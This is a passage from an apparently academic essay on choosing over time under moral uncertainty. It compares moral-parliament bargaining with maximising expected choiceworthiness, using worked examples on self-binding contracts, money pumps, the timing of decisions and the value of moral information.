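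Including every conceivable theory in the bargain would also make deals harder to reach. If two theories rank all plans in exactly opposite orders, no plan can benefit both, so at least one gains nothing and Nash's product is never above zero. Even a theory with a credence of 0.1% could block every deal between the others if its ranking were the reverse of one of theirs. Demski acknowledges this flaw in his proposal and suggests looking for plans that are optimal for a large enough coalition of hypotheses instead of all of them.

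### Working out the plan

Even with a short list of theories, the plan grows quickly. If an agent expects ten occasions on which her credences might change in either of two ways, her plan must cover 1,024 sequences, and a lifetime holds far more than ten such occasions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any usable method must let people solve a small part of the problem and get roughly the answer they would get by solving all of it. Priorities shows that bargaining fails this test.

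Critch's theorem lets the agent avoid part of this difficulty. Once she has starting weights, she doesn't need to bargain at every choice. She multiplies each theory's weight by how well that theory has predicted her evidence, and picks the action with the highest weighted sum. Hänni and Popper observe that this is equivalent to maximising expected choiceworthiness with updated credences, given some choice of scale for each theory. She still has to estimate how her present action will affect later ones, as anyone who plans ahead must, but she no longer has to consider what every delegate would demand in every branch.

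She does need the starting weights, which strictly come from the bargain over the whole plan, but a rough guess is sometimes enough. In Priorities with a shared forecast, she buys 100 D and then 100 F whenever theory 1's starting weight is between one ninth and eight ninths. If the delegates are certain of their theories, her guess must be much more accurate. After her credence in theory 1 rises to 90%, she buys 100 F if that theory started with 46% of the weight, but 100 E if it started with 48%.

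## Maximising expected choiceworthiness instead of bargaining

An agent may wonder why she needs delegates if she can carry out their plan by weighting the theories and adding up. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the main rival to bargaining, doesn't use delegates. At each choice, the agent picks the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by her current credences. The method involves no exchange of concessions for promises, so when her credences change, she has no deal to keep or break.

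MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), partly by analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty about facts. Expected utility theory weights each outcome's value by its probability, and they argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. The analogy matters for choice over time because someone who maximises expected utility can plan for what she may learn and still agree with her plan after learning it. Newberry and Ord propose the moral parliament, but they say that wanting to avoid dominated sequences of choices pushes one towards maximising expected choiceworthiness.

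### Priorities without delegates

Suppose that the two theories in Priorities share a scale, so that a point on one matters as much as a point on the other. If p is the agent's credence in theory 1, the expected choiceworthiness of one unit of each good is:

D: 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

E: 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2

F: p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p

At time 1 her credence in theory 1 is 50%, so a unit of D is worth 5.5 and a unit of E is worth 2, and she buys 100 D. If her credence then rises to 90%, a unit of F is worth 1.9, slightly less than E, so she buys 100 E. If it falls to 10%, a unit of F is worth 9.1, so she buys 100 F.

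To see whether she would have planned this at time 1, suppose again that a rise and a fall are equally likely, and that either would be a response to evidence. The chance that theory 1 is correct and her credence rises is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The chance that theory 2 is correct and her credence in theory 1 rises anyway is 5%. The figures for a fall are the reverse. The plan that switches to E only after a rise therefore has an expected choiceworthiness of

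0.45 × 1,200 + 0.05 × 300 + 0.05 × 1,100 + 0.45 × 1,100 = 1,105

| Plan for time 2, after buying 100 D | Expected choiceworthiness at time 1 |
|---|---|
| E after a rise, F after a fall | 1,105 |
| F either way | 1,100 |
| E either way | 750 |
| F after a rise, E after a fall | 745 |

Starting with E instead of D would lower every figure by 350. So the best plan at time 1 is the one she will carry out at time 2 just by consulting her new credences. Delegates choose the same plan if each is certain of its own theory and they start with equal weights.

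### Why she still agrees with the plan

The same thing happens in any case of this kind. Let y stand for the various things she might learn, a_y for what her plan has her do after learning y, and V_T for choiceworthiness according to theory T. At time 1, the plan's expected choiceworthiness is

Σ_y p(y) × [ Σ_T p(T | y) × V_T(a_y) ]

If she has learned y by time 2, she will then maximise the quantity in square brackets, provided that her credence in T is p(T | y). Each bracket depends only on what she does in that one case, so the plan that maximises the whole sum also maximises each bracket. Apart from ties, she therefore cannot come to prefer a different choice at time 2.

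The proof assumes that she updates by conditioning on evidence, so it fails if her credences merely drift. It also assumes that the exchange rate between the theories' scales stays the same, and that no theory's verdict on one case depends on what she would have done in another.

A bargain doesn't split up in this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that maximising their weighted Nash product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the delegates' gains. With a fixed disagreement point, credence enters this sum as a weight, as it does in the average. But because of the logarithm, a further point adds less to the sum when a delegate already expects many. What the plan gives a delegate if credence in its theory falls therefore affects how much its gains count if that credence rises, so the agent can't settle the two cases separately.

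Past purchases cause the same difficulty. By time 2, the 100 D she has bought add 1,000 points to theory 1's score and 100 to theory 2's, whatever she buys next. Adding a constant to every option cannot change which has the highest average, so an agent who averages can ignore what she has already bought, but a bargainer can't. If her credence stays at 50%, the Nash solution at time 2 is 100 F if the delegates count the earlier D, and 50 E and 50 F if they ignore it.

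### Choosing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Someone who bargains again before each choice can end up rejecting their own earlier plan, even if their credences never change. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, James is choosing between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Suppose he has 50% credence in a theory favouring each and must give his whole budget to one of them. With the anti-utopia disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a coin. The coin lands on animals. Before he pays, James has the same options and credences as before, so the Nash solution is to toss again. If he maximised expected choiceworthiness, he would never strictly prefer a toss to the better of the two charities, and he would have no reason to repeat it.

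In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) worked out which collective choice rules avoid this kind of conflict. His parties are people, and a rule picks one allocation of utility from each set of available allocations. The sets must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two available allocations is also available. They must also be comprehensive, meaning that any allocation that gives nobody more than an available one is also available.

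Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two such sets a group faces. The group can agree now on what to do in each case, or wait and apply its rule to whichever set comes up. Myerson's linearity condition requires each party's expected utility to be the same under both procedures. He proves that a rule that satisfies this condition and always picks a Pareto-optimal allocation must be utilitarian, which here means that it maximises a sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights.

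Priorities helps to show why. An agent who bargains afresh at 50% misses the gains from the swap. These gains exist because the two purchases trade the theories' points at different rates. At time 1, theory 1 can gain eight points for each one that theory 2 loses, and at time 2 the reverse is true. The only way to rule out such gains for every pair of problems is to trade the theories' points at the same rate everywhere, as fixed weights do.

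Myerson's other theorem uses a weaker condition, concavity, which requires that no party expects to do worse from an early choice than from waiting. He adds Pareto optimality and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing options the rule would not have picked leaves its choice unchanged. A rule that meets all three conditions must be either utilitarian or egalitarian (roughly, equalising the parties' gains on some fixed scale). Nash's solution meets the last two conditions but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it must violate concavity. With Nash's solution, a delegate can therefore sometimes expect to do worse by bargaining early than by waiting.

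Critch's theorem shows how to reconcile Myerson's fixed weights with changing credences. The starting weights stay the same, but each theory's points are also multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that theory.

### Plans that are worse by every theory's lights

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) uses choices made over time to argue against methods that avoid comparing theories. His main target is the rule, which he once defended, that a person should follow whichever theory she finds most likely.

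In his central case, someone starts with 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will favour one of them. Suppose it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%. She will then choose between "up", worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and "down", worth 4 on both. If she follows the theory she finds more likely, she will choose "up" whichever theory the argument favours.

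Gustafsson calculates the policy's expected value according to each theory, assuming that the theory is correct and that the agent hasn't yet read the argument. There would be a 60% chance that the argument favoured that theory, so the expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Going down in both cases would give 4. The agent can therefore see in advance, without a common scale, that her policy does worse whichever theory is correct. The result holds as long as the argument leaves her credence in the favoured theory below 75%.

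The stakes here depend on what the argument turns out to show, which may seem odd. In a longer version, Gustafsson has a separate random event set the stakes instead. Following the likelier theory then yields an expected 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for going down every time.

He does not discuss bargaining, but his argument applies to some forms of it. If she bargains afresh after reading, with the anti-utopia or random dictator disagreement point, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives her a 60% chance of going up. The expected value for each theory, if it were correct, would then be 3.64, which is still less than 4. The resource-share model gives the same lottery, since neither delegate has anything to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a version that replaces such a lottery with its most likely outcome, but then she goes up every time and the value for each theory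 falls back to 3.4. Recomputing the deal as Lloyd proposes doesn't help either, because his delegates would already know what the argument showed and so would have no earlier uncertainty to trade on.

Bargaining before she reads avoids the problem. The delegates would agree on going down in both cases, and she would have to stick to that agreement afterwards. Gustafsson considers a similar defence of his old rule and rejects it. In his view, a conscientious person shouldn't ignore new moral evidence, and the moment when she adopted her plan has no more authority than the present. He also appeals to his principle that options she can no longer reach don't matter. Someone who believes that deals bind will deny this principle, because on that view the options she gave up explain what she now owes.

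The same test separates the methods in Priorities. Each theory's column gives its expected score on the assumption that it is correct.

| What the agent does in Priorities | Theory 1, if correct | Theory 2, if correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected choiceworthiness | 1,190 | 1,020 | 1,105 |
| Recomputes the deal, with Lloyd's rule | 1,144 | 1,061 | 1,102 |
| Keeps the deal | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
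| Bargains afresh throughout | 782 | 1,006 | 894 |

Bargaining afresh is worse than maximising expected choiceworthiness according to both theories. Neither of the other two methods is worse according to both, and each comes within half a percent of the best average, so on these numbers an agent who keeps her deals loses very little.

The test somewhat favours averaging, because it calculates each theory's expected value on the assumption that the theory is correct. Gustafsson describes another case in which averaging yields an expected 4 on each theory by this measure, and the opposite plan yields 3. If the calculation used the agent's own 50/50 forecast of the news instead, averaging would yield 3 and the opposite plan 4, so averaging would be worse on every theory. Gustafsson concludes that the second measure must be wrong, since it would rule out averaging even when theories share a scale.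 A bargainer can reject that reason, but she still has to answer the central case, where going up is worse on both measures.

### What the common scale decides

The agent bought E after the rise because E was worth 2 and F was worth 1.9. That margin depends on the assumed exchange rate between the two theories' points. If one point on theory 2 is worth more than 1.125 points on theory 1, she buys 100 F instead. If it is worth more than 8, she also buys E rather than D at time 1.

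Gustafsson doubts that anyone can find a non-arbitrary rate. For example, if one unit of total welfare matters as much to total utilitarianism as one unit of average welfare matters to average utilitarianism, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate looks just as arbitrary. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that a single universal scale of choiceworthiness might apply to all theories. Gustafsson replies that there could then be two versions of utilitarianism that rank everything the same way, but with every difference in choiceworthiness twice as large on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so a person has no basis for dividing her credence between them.

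Even so, he thinks maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best method available. An arbitrary exchange rate still keeps a person's choices consistent over time as long as she never changes it. But in Priorities, that arbitrary rate determines whether theory 2 gets 100 units of F or none after a rise.

One could try to derive the rate from the options themselves, for example by treating the gap between the best and worst option as equally large on every theory. Over both purchases in Priorities, that gap is 900 points on each theory, so the original scale does not change. On that scale, she plans to buy F if her credence in theory 1 rises only to 60%. But if she recalculates the scale at time 2, when only E and F are available, the gap is one point per unit on theory 1 and eight on theory 2. If she treats these gaps as equal, she follows the more probable theory, theory 1, and buys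 E, abandoning her plan.

Gustafsson shows that this method also fails in his central case. Two methods that MacAskill and his co-authors have proposed for theories without a common scale fail there too. One equalises the variance of each theory's scores, and the other scores options by their rank. The consistency proof therefore covers only the part of their account that assumes theories are comparable.

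Economists have studied a bargaining solution with the same structure, called the relative utilitarian solution. It maximises the sum of the parties' proportional gains, so the units of each party's utility do not affect it. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) derives it by replacing Nash's independence axiom with a weak form of linearity. The paper finds that, unlike Nash's solution, it is efficient in advance when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) adds a version with unequal weights, which could represent credences. It also shows that dropping the requirement that units not matter, and imposing Nash's independence axiom in full, leads to the ordinary utilitarian sum. An agent who used proportional gains would still have to fix her proportions once, over the whole plan, to avoid the reversal at 60%.

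### Replies from the bargainers

Kaczmarek and colleagues question the analogy with expected utility. A gambler can measure every outcome at a casino in dollars, but there is no common unit for a theory that only permits and forbids and one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. They also think a method for moral uncertainty should look for good compromises rather than good gambles, and they quote an earlier paper where MacAskill himself describes the task as finding "the best compromise" among competing theories.

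Averaging rarely produces compromises. At time 2 in Priorities, the agent spends everything on F if her credence in theory 1 is 88%, and nothing on it if her credence is 89%. Kaczmarek and colleagues make a similar point about a donor whose credences, like the banker's, are 60% and 40%. According to each theory, a dollar given to its own charity is worth five times as much as a dollar given to the other. If the donor averages on a common scale, she gives everything to the first theory's charity, but Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split her money 60/40.

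Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find splitting appealing but doubt that the Nash product explains why. According to the Nash product, James would do just as well to flip a suitably weighted coin and give his whole budget to the winning charity as to divide it between the two. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin.

Bargainers also object that averaging lets an improbable theory determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. If the agent is 99% sure of theory 1, but each of theory 2's points counts for 13 of theory 1's, she still spends her whole second budget on F. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe someone who has almost no faith in a certain religion but must weigh saving a child's life against the tiny chance of saving a soul from eternal damnation. Since the Nash solution uses no common scale, a delegate cannot gain influence by declaring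 enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that bargaining doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because a disagreement point that is terrible for the likelier theory can let the unlikely one determine the choice. They are also not sure that it is a mistake to let enormous stakes decide.

Another complaint is that averaging demands too much. George can buy his dream car or give the money to a charity that will save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense theory on which either choice is permissible, but he has some credence in a stricter theory on which keeping the money is gravely wrong. If the common-sense theory ranks the two choices equally, averaging favours giving away every dollar, however low that credence is. On Kaczmarek and colleagues' model, he has to give only the share that matches his credence in the stricter theory.

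A bargainer will find it hardest to accept how averaging treats theory 2 in Priorities. At time 1 the agent buys D, which theory 2 ranks below E. If her credence in theory 1 then rises to 90%, she buys no F, and theory 2 ends with 300 points, compared with 430 if she had bargained afresh both times and 705 if she had recomputed the deal. A defender of averaging can answer that theory 2 never made a concession, because the agent bought D on its expected merits and promised nothing in return, and that if theory 2 is correct, the evidence will probably favour it and she will then buy 100 F. This answer is weaker for a person whose credences are more like a mixture of her own concerns, because for her, ending with only 300 points is a real loss even if the evidence goes against theory 2.

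## Whether an agent can exploit itself through changes it foresees

When the agent in Priorities bargains again, the outcome is worse by both theories' standards than one she could have reached, and she can work this out before she buys anything. A critic may object that she seems to be exploiting herself if she knows how her credences might change and still takes steps that together leave her worse off according to every theory she takes seriously. Gustafsson has made this objection to people who follow whichever theory they find most likely.

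A weaker charge is that the agent acts in ways her later credences will condemn, which is true of almost anyone who changes her mind. The stronger charge is harder to dismiss, because no shift of credence among her theories could make the result look good.

### What a money pump requires

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets strict conditions for when exploitation reveals irrationality. The victim must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, and she must know from the start every offer she will face. If the exploiter knows something she doesn't, her loss may show only her ignorance. Gustafsson also keeps her preferences fixed, because he wants to find fault with a set of preferences, not with changing them. He treats giving an exploiter something for nothing as a separate worry from merely missing a better sequence of choices.

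A moral parliament that decides by majority vote can meet these conditions even when credences stay the same. Take the agent whose delegates vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by a two-thirds majority. She now holds A and knows which offers are coming. She can pay a dollar to keep A for good. If she declines, she can take B for good. If she declines that too, she must choose between A and C.

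At the last stage she would take C. Her delegates foresee this, so they treat the second offer as a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A with a dollar less. If two-thirds of them still prefer A at that price, she pays the dollar, although she could have kept A without paying if she had declined every offer. Gustafsson uses this sequence to show that looking ahead does not always protect people with cyclic preferences.

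Nash bargaining with a fixed disagreement point avoids such circles, but an agent who uses it can still be money-pumped. In one example, James has 100 units to give to one of two charities and tosses a coin to choose between them. The first toss is free, and he can buy two more for 10 units each. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, another toss always scores higher than a definite gift, even if James foresees that he will buy the next one as well. He therefore buys both and gives 80 units to whichever charity wins the last toss. If he had stopped after the first, each charity would have had the same even chance of getting 100.

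Neither pump requires a change in credence. An agent who foresees a change can be exploited in another way if her present credence differs from the probability-weighted average of the credences she expects to have later. Suppose the donor has 50% credence in the human-centred theory, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it will rise to 90% and a 30% chance that it will fall to 10%. Today she sells, for $50, a promise to pay $100 if the theory is correct. Next month she buys the promise back at the fair price given her new credence, either $90 or $10. If she also accepts a side bet, fair by her own forecast, that pays her $24 if her credence rises and costs her $56 if it falls, she loses $16 in total whichever way her credence moves.

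She loses $16 either way. Nobody has to find out which theory is correct, because the promise is cancelled before it falls due.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that some sure losses of this general kind show that a person's credences are incoherent, while others show only self-doubt. Someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly should not raise her present credence that she can fly. A bettor could profit from the gap between her present and future credences, but her present beliefs are sensible. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects Briggs's test for separating the two kinds of loss, arguing that the test sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

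In the examples that follow, the agent's forecasts obey the averaging rule, so this set of bets is not available, and her losses come from how she bargains.

### Refusing to trade

Suppose that in Priorities any deal lapses when credences change, and the agent expects her credence in theory 1 to move from 50% to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. Theory 2's delegate must decide whether to give up its 50 units of E at time 1. Theory 2 averages 700 if the delegate concedes and 750 if it doesn't, so the delegate refuses. Each theory then averages 750 instead of the 1,100 it would have averaged under a lasting deal.

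Theory 2 would lose only 50 points from the concession and theory 1 would gain an extra 400, so theory 1's delegate has good reason to offer compensation but no effective way to provide it. At time 1 it could only give back some of the E, which would undo part of the concession. A promise of extra F at time 2 would be worthless, because the delegates will bargain again from scratch then.

This is a large inefficiency, but it isn't a money pump. Nobody takes anything from the agent, and she never held the goods that the swap would have given her. Still, the loss occurs whichever way her credence moves. The outcome is worth 790 and 430 on the two theories after a rise, and 710 and 1,070 after a fall. All four figures are below 1,100, so even an agent nearly sure of theory 1 can see that the swap would have been better on both theories.

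How much the foreseen shift contributes to the loss depends on how easily deals lapse. If they lapse after every purchase, the agent loses the same 350 on each theory even when her credences never change. If they lapse only when her credences change, theory 2's delegate refuses only when a change is very likely, so the trade fails because the agent is confident that she will change her mind.

### Paying to tie one's hands

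An agent who foresees this problem may look for a way to make a deal last. Resolving to keep it may not be enough. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve, because someone who could still decide otherwise has not gained the benefits of a commitment. The agent may therefore be willing to pay for a contract that she cannot break.

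Suppose that she will receive a budget of 100 units after her credences have moved from 50/50 to 90/10 or 10/90, with equal chances, and that she will then divide it in proportion to her credences. Each delegate values a share of *s* units at √s, so each further unit adds less than the one before. By the agent's forecast, a delegate can expect

½√90 + ½√10 ≈ 6.32

A guaranteed 40 units would be worth the same, since √40 is also about 6.32. Suppose someone offers her an unbreakable contract that fixes equal shares. At a price of 20 units, each delegate would get 40. At any lower price each would get more than 40, so both vote to buy it.

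Suppose she pays 15 for the contract. Each theory then gets 42.5 units, whatever happens to her credences. If her credence in theory 1 later rises to 90%, she will regret the purchase, because theory 1 would have had 90 units without the contract. Theory 2's delegate will not regret it, because theory 2 would have had only 10.

She could have kept all 100 units and given 50 to each theory, which would have left each theory with 7.5 more units. Instead, she spent 15 units on a restraint she could have exercised for free. This looks like a money pump, and the seller takes no risk.

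The agent could reply that free restraint was never possible, because she knew that her later self would divide the money 90/10. Gustafsson considers a similar defence of people with circular preferences. He grants that their first choice may be sensible, but faults the preferences that made the better option unavailable. His argument assumes that those preferences stay the same. Here the better option is unavailable because the agent's credences will have changed, so she is not caught in a money pump in his strict sense.

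A seller could do still better against someone who doesn't look ahead. He sells her the contract for 10 units, waits until her credence in theory 1 has risen to 90%, and then offers to cancel the contract for another 10. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula with the anti-utopia point, she accepts, because the formula now ranks a 90/10 split of 80 units above an equal split of 90. Theory 1 gets 72 units and theory 2 gets 8. Without the seller, they would have had 90 and 10, so she is worse off on both theories. The trick fails against an agent who knows he will offer to cancel, because she can see that the contract won't last and has no reason to buy it.

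The delegates' willingness to burn 20 units also depends on whose forecast they use. If the shift comes from evidence and each delegate is certain of its own theory, each expects a 90% chance of getting the 90 units. It then values the uncertain share at 0.9√90 + 0.1√10, or about 8.85, the same as a guaranteed 78 units. Neither would give up any units to get equal shares, and both would give up as many as 36 units to escape a contract that imposed them.

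Political philosophers disagree about when a group may bind its successors. Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, begins with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will overpower his judgement. Jeremy Waldron objects that constitutions are different, because a later majority that wants to change the law has not lost its reason, and we have no grounds for treating the founders' opinion as the community's real one. The objection applies even more strongly to a morally uncertain agent than to a country, if she expects her later credences to rest on more evidence.

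Kis answers that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if they will all remain rational, because one decision procedure may be more likely than another to lead to correct decisions. The contract for equal shares does badly by that standard. Before seeing the evidence, the agent can expect the correct theory to receive 82 units if she follows her later credences, but at most 50 under the contract. On Kis's argument, she therefore has better reason to commit to a method of responding to evidence than to fix the result beforehand.

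### Hurrying and waiting

A delegate who expects its influence to change may try to change the timing of a decision instead of its terms. Newberry and Ord largely avoid this problem by having the parliament appear whenever a decision arises. But many decisions can wait, so someone has to choose when to make them. A donor, for example, can give this month or next year.

Suppose the agent gives all her money to whichever theory has the majority. She has 60% credence in theory 1, and next month's evidence will move it to 80% or 40%, with equal chances. Her money is worth 100 units now and will be worth 150 next month. Theory 1's delegate votes to spend now because that secures 100 units, while waiting gives it an even chance of 150, which is worth 75 on average.

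Spending now loses fifty units of growth. The delegates could have agreed to wait and then give 110 units to theory 1 and 40 to theory 2, which would have been better on both theories. But once the evidence arrives, one of them will have the votes to break the agreement. If they spend now for that reason, they forgo a trade over time, which is inefficient for the same reason as forgoing any other trade that benefits both sides.

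Proportional chances voting removes this motive. A delegate with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning today and, averaging over the possible shifts in credence, the same chance next month. If it values each unit of the budget equally, it waits for the larger budget.

With diminishing returns, the delegates again have a motive to spend early. Suppose credences are 50/50 and about to move to 90/10 or 10/90, and each delegate values *s* units at √s. Each then values its uncertain later share as much as a guaranteed 40% of the budget. If the budget will grow from 100 units today to less than 125 next month, each delegate prefers 50 units now, so both vote to spend at once. Both would have done better by waiting and dividing the larger sum equally.

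Economists have found similar incentives in models of governments. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, governments borrow more than a social planner would. They borrow more when the competing parties are further apart and when the government is more likely to lose office. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that expects a successor who favours more public spending. If the government is stubborn enough, in a technical sense, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power, and the debt restricts what its successor can do.

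A currently powerful delegate could do the same by having the agent borrow against her future income and spend the loan now. Forbidding this might not help much. Bouton, Lizzeri and Persico (2016), in *The Political Economy of Debt and Entitlements*, prove that in their model a limit on debt leads groups in power to create more entitlements, which claim future resources directly. If an agent bans early spending, her dominant delegate might likewise favour long-term pledges to its preferred charity.

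The analogy is limited because a government can reasonably expect to lose the next election, whereas a rational agent cannot expect evidence to lower her credence in a theory on average. Her delegates have a reason to hurry only if they care about something other than the average, such as losing a majority or ending up with a very small share.

Delegates who are certain of their own theories instead favor waiting. In the 50/50 case, each values waiting as highly as a guaranteed 78% of the later budget, so both would wait even if the delay shrank the budget from 100 units to about 64. Accepting that loss isn't obviously a mistake, even though it looks wasteful on the agent's forecast, because waiting lets her send more of the remaining money to the theory that is probably correct. Delegates might also try to influence which arguments the agent hears before she decides.

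None of these examples contains a money pump in Gustafsson's sense. When both delegates hurry, the result is inefficient. A delegate who forces an early decision that the other opposes may also leave the agent with regrets if her credence later moves towards the losing side.

### How the five methods fare

The table uses the agent's own forecast. The first column gives the average scores of theories 1 and 2 in Priorities, and the second concerns the 100-unit budget with diminishing returns.

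| Method | Trading in Priorities | Paying to fix equal shares | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains afresh | No trade: 750 and 750 | Pays up to 20 units | Spends 100 now unless waiting yields more than 125 |
| Keeps deals | Trades: 1,100 and 1,100 | Fixes them for free | Can agree to wait; delegates may rush to make deals |
| Recomputes deals | Trades: 1,125 and 903 | Pays nothing, but the shares don't last | Favours whichever theory receives its money first |
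| Bargains once over a plan | Plans the swap: 1,100 and 1,100 | Fixes them for free | Can plan to wait; the date of the meeting matters |
| Maximises expected choiceworthiness | Needs no trade: 1,150 and 700 | Pays nothing | Waits when the evidence is worth the cost |

An agent who keeps her deals avoids the first two problems because her commitment binds her as a contract would. The third problem takes a different form. A deal preserves the influence each delegate had when they made it, so a delegate whose theory has high credence today has a reason to settle as many future decisions as it can now.

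Lloyd has the agent's delegates believe that their deals will be strictly enforced. If she recomputes those deals, this belief also keeps the delegates from paying for an outside contract, because they expect a promise of equal shares to be honoured. But when her credence in one theory rises to 90%, she recomputes and divides the money 90/10. This method also favours whichever theory is paid first, so if the agent could choose the order, each delegate would press to have its own good bought first.

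Delegates who bargain over a whole plan can include waiting and equal shares in it from the start. Their only remaining way to manipulate the outcome is through the date of the meeting, since each delegate would like to meet while the agent's credence in its theory is high. But delegates who are certain of their theories would not plan for equal shares.

An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness has no delegates to distrust one another. If the two theories share a scale and she values money as they do, a rise to 90% leads her to give about 98.8 units to theory 1 and 1.2 to theory 2. She planned to do this, so she would not pay anything to stop herself. But her plan does not escape the charge of self-exploitation on every way of measuring the loss:

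| How she divides the 100 units after the shift | Each theory's average, by her forecast | Each theory's average, if that theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| In proportion to her credences | 6.32 | 8.85 |
| To maximise expected choiceworthiness | 5.52 | 9.06 |

On the agent's own forecast, averaging is worse than equal shares according to both theories, but the ranking reverses if one asks how each theory would fare if it were correct. A critic who says that the agent has harmed herself according to every theory must therefore say which measure she should use. Dividing the money by credence, as she would if she bargained afresh, ranks between the two options on both measures, below equal shares on the first and below averaging on the second.

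### Disagreement with one's later self

A defender of bargaining afresh can accept all these losses and deny that they show any irrationality. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) discusses a version of Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a left-wing radical at twenty and knows that he will be just as firmly right-wing by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each gift seems best to him when he makes it, but together they cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither gift than both.

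Hedden compares the young man and the old one to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. People do not usually conclude that the prisoners are irrational, because they had different aims and neither could control the other. Hedden thinks the same is true of one person at different times, and points out that philosophers rarely call it irrational just to change one's preferences, even though such changes can lead to predictable losses.

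Briggs thinks that this kind of separation between selves can go too far. David Christensen had argued that believing something today and denying it tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. Briggs replies that people could not plan or reason over time unless their earlier and later selves fitted together better than two strangers do. On Briggs's view, a person may change her mind, but she should not adopt a policy of changing it in ways that make no sense to her now.

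The donor who plans to read a book about animals meets that standard, as far as her credences go. She already thinks that she should believe whatever the book gives her reason to believe. But she may not endorse how she will divide her money afterwards. If her delegates share her forecast, both would now prefer equal shares and know that she will not choose them later. Her bargaining policy then conflicts with what both delegates want today, even though her policy for changing her beliefs is coherent.

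Gustafsson replies to Hedden that the prisoners want different things, while the victim of a money pump wants the same things throughout. Her later self also knows what her earlier self did, so the two should be able to coordinate. This reply does not undermine Hedden's defence of an agent who buys the contract for equal shares and regrets it when her credence is 90%, because her credences have changed. But it counts against James, who buys his third toss with the same credences he had before the first. It also counts against an agent who bargains again in Priorities while her credence stays at 50%, and loses 350 points on each theory.

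Hedden also limits his defence to people who cannot bind their later selves, or who don't know that they can. A rational nobleman who could control his later giving would not let the two gifts cancel out. Similarly, an agent who can sign a free and enforceable contract at time 1 of Priorities cannot blame her later credences if she fails to sign it. If the contract has a price, she has to weigh it against what she would lose through the disagreement.

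## Whether the theories would want the agent to learn

The donor can avoid a disagreement with her later self more easily by leaving the book about animals unread than by signing a contract. If she doesn't read it, her credences will stay at 50%. Her delegates have a stake in whether she reads it, because what she reads affects how much influence each of them will have.

### What moral information is worth

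Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives a clear account of why she should read it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the term "moral information" for anything that should change a person's credence in some fundamental moral claim, whether it is an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of what she would choose with it, minus that of what she would choose without it:

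Σ_y p(y) × max_a [ Σ_T p(T | y) × V_T(a) ] − max_a [ Σ_T p(T) × V_T(a) ]

Here max_a means the score of the best available option, and y again stands for the things she might learn. The result is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns and choose as she would have anyway. It is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give to malaria nets or to campaigns for cage-free eggs. The nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. She is 99% sure that cage-free conditions have no moral value, but has 1% credence in a view on which the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million such years. The campaigns' expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she funds the nets. If she could find out for certain which view is right, she would have a 1% chance of switching to the campaigns and gaining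 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of nets.

Real moral inquiry is less reliable. If she thinks philosophical argument, on balance, favors the right side 90% of the time, studying it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75%, it is worth about $300,000. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because she would fund the nets whatever she read.

### Lloyd's oracle

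Lloyd wants bargaining to give moral information a value too, and tests it with an oracle. At time 1, an agent with 50% credence in each of two theories can pay a fee to an infallible oracle, who will tell her which theory is true. At time 2, she spends 100 units on X, Y and Z, which the theories value as follows:

Theory 1: 10x + 9y − 10z

Theory 2: −10x + 9y + 10z

On both theories, each dollar of the fee costs one point.

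Suppose she doesn't consult the oracle. If each delegate spent its own half of the budget, they would buy 50 X and 50 Z, which cancel out and leave both theories with 0. The delegates agree on 100 Y instead, which gives each theory 900.

If the agent consults the oracle, she will become certain of one theory, and that theory's delegate will own the whole budget. Theory 1's delegate is certain that theory 1 is true, so it expects the oracle to confirm this. It then expects the agent to buy 100 X, for a score of 1,000 minus the fee. Theory 2's delegate expects the same score from 100 Z. Both delegates therefore vote to consult the oracle at any fee below $100.

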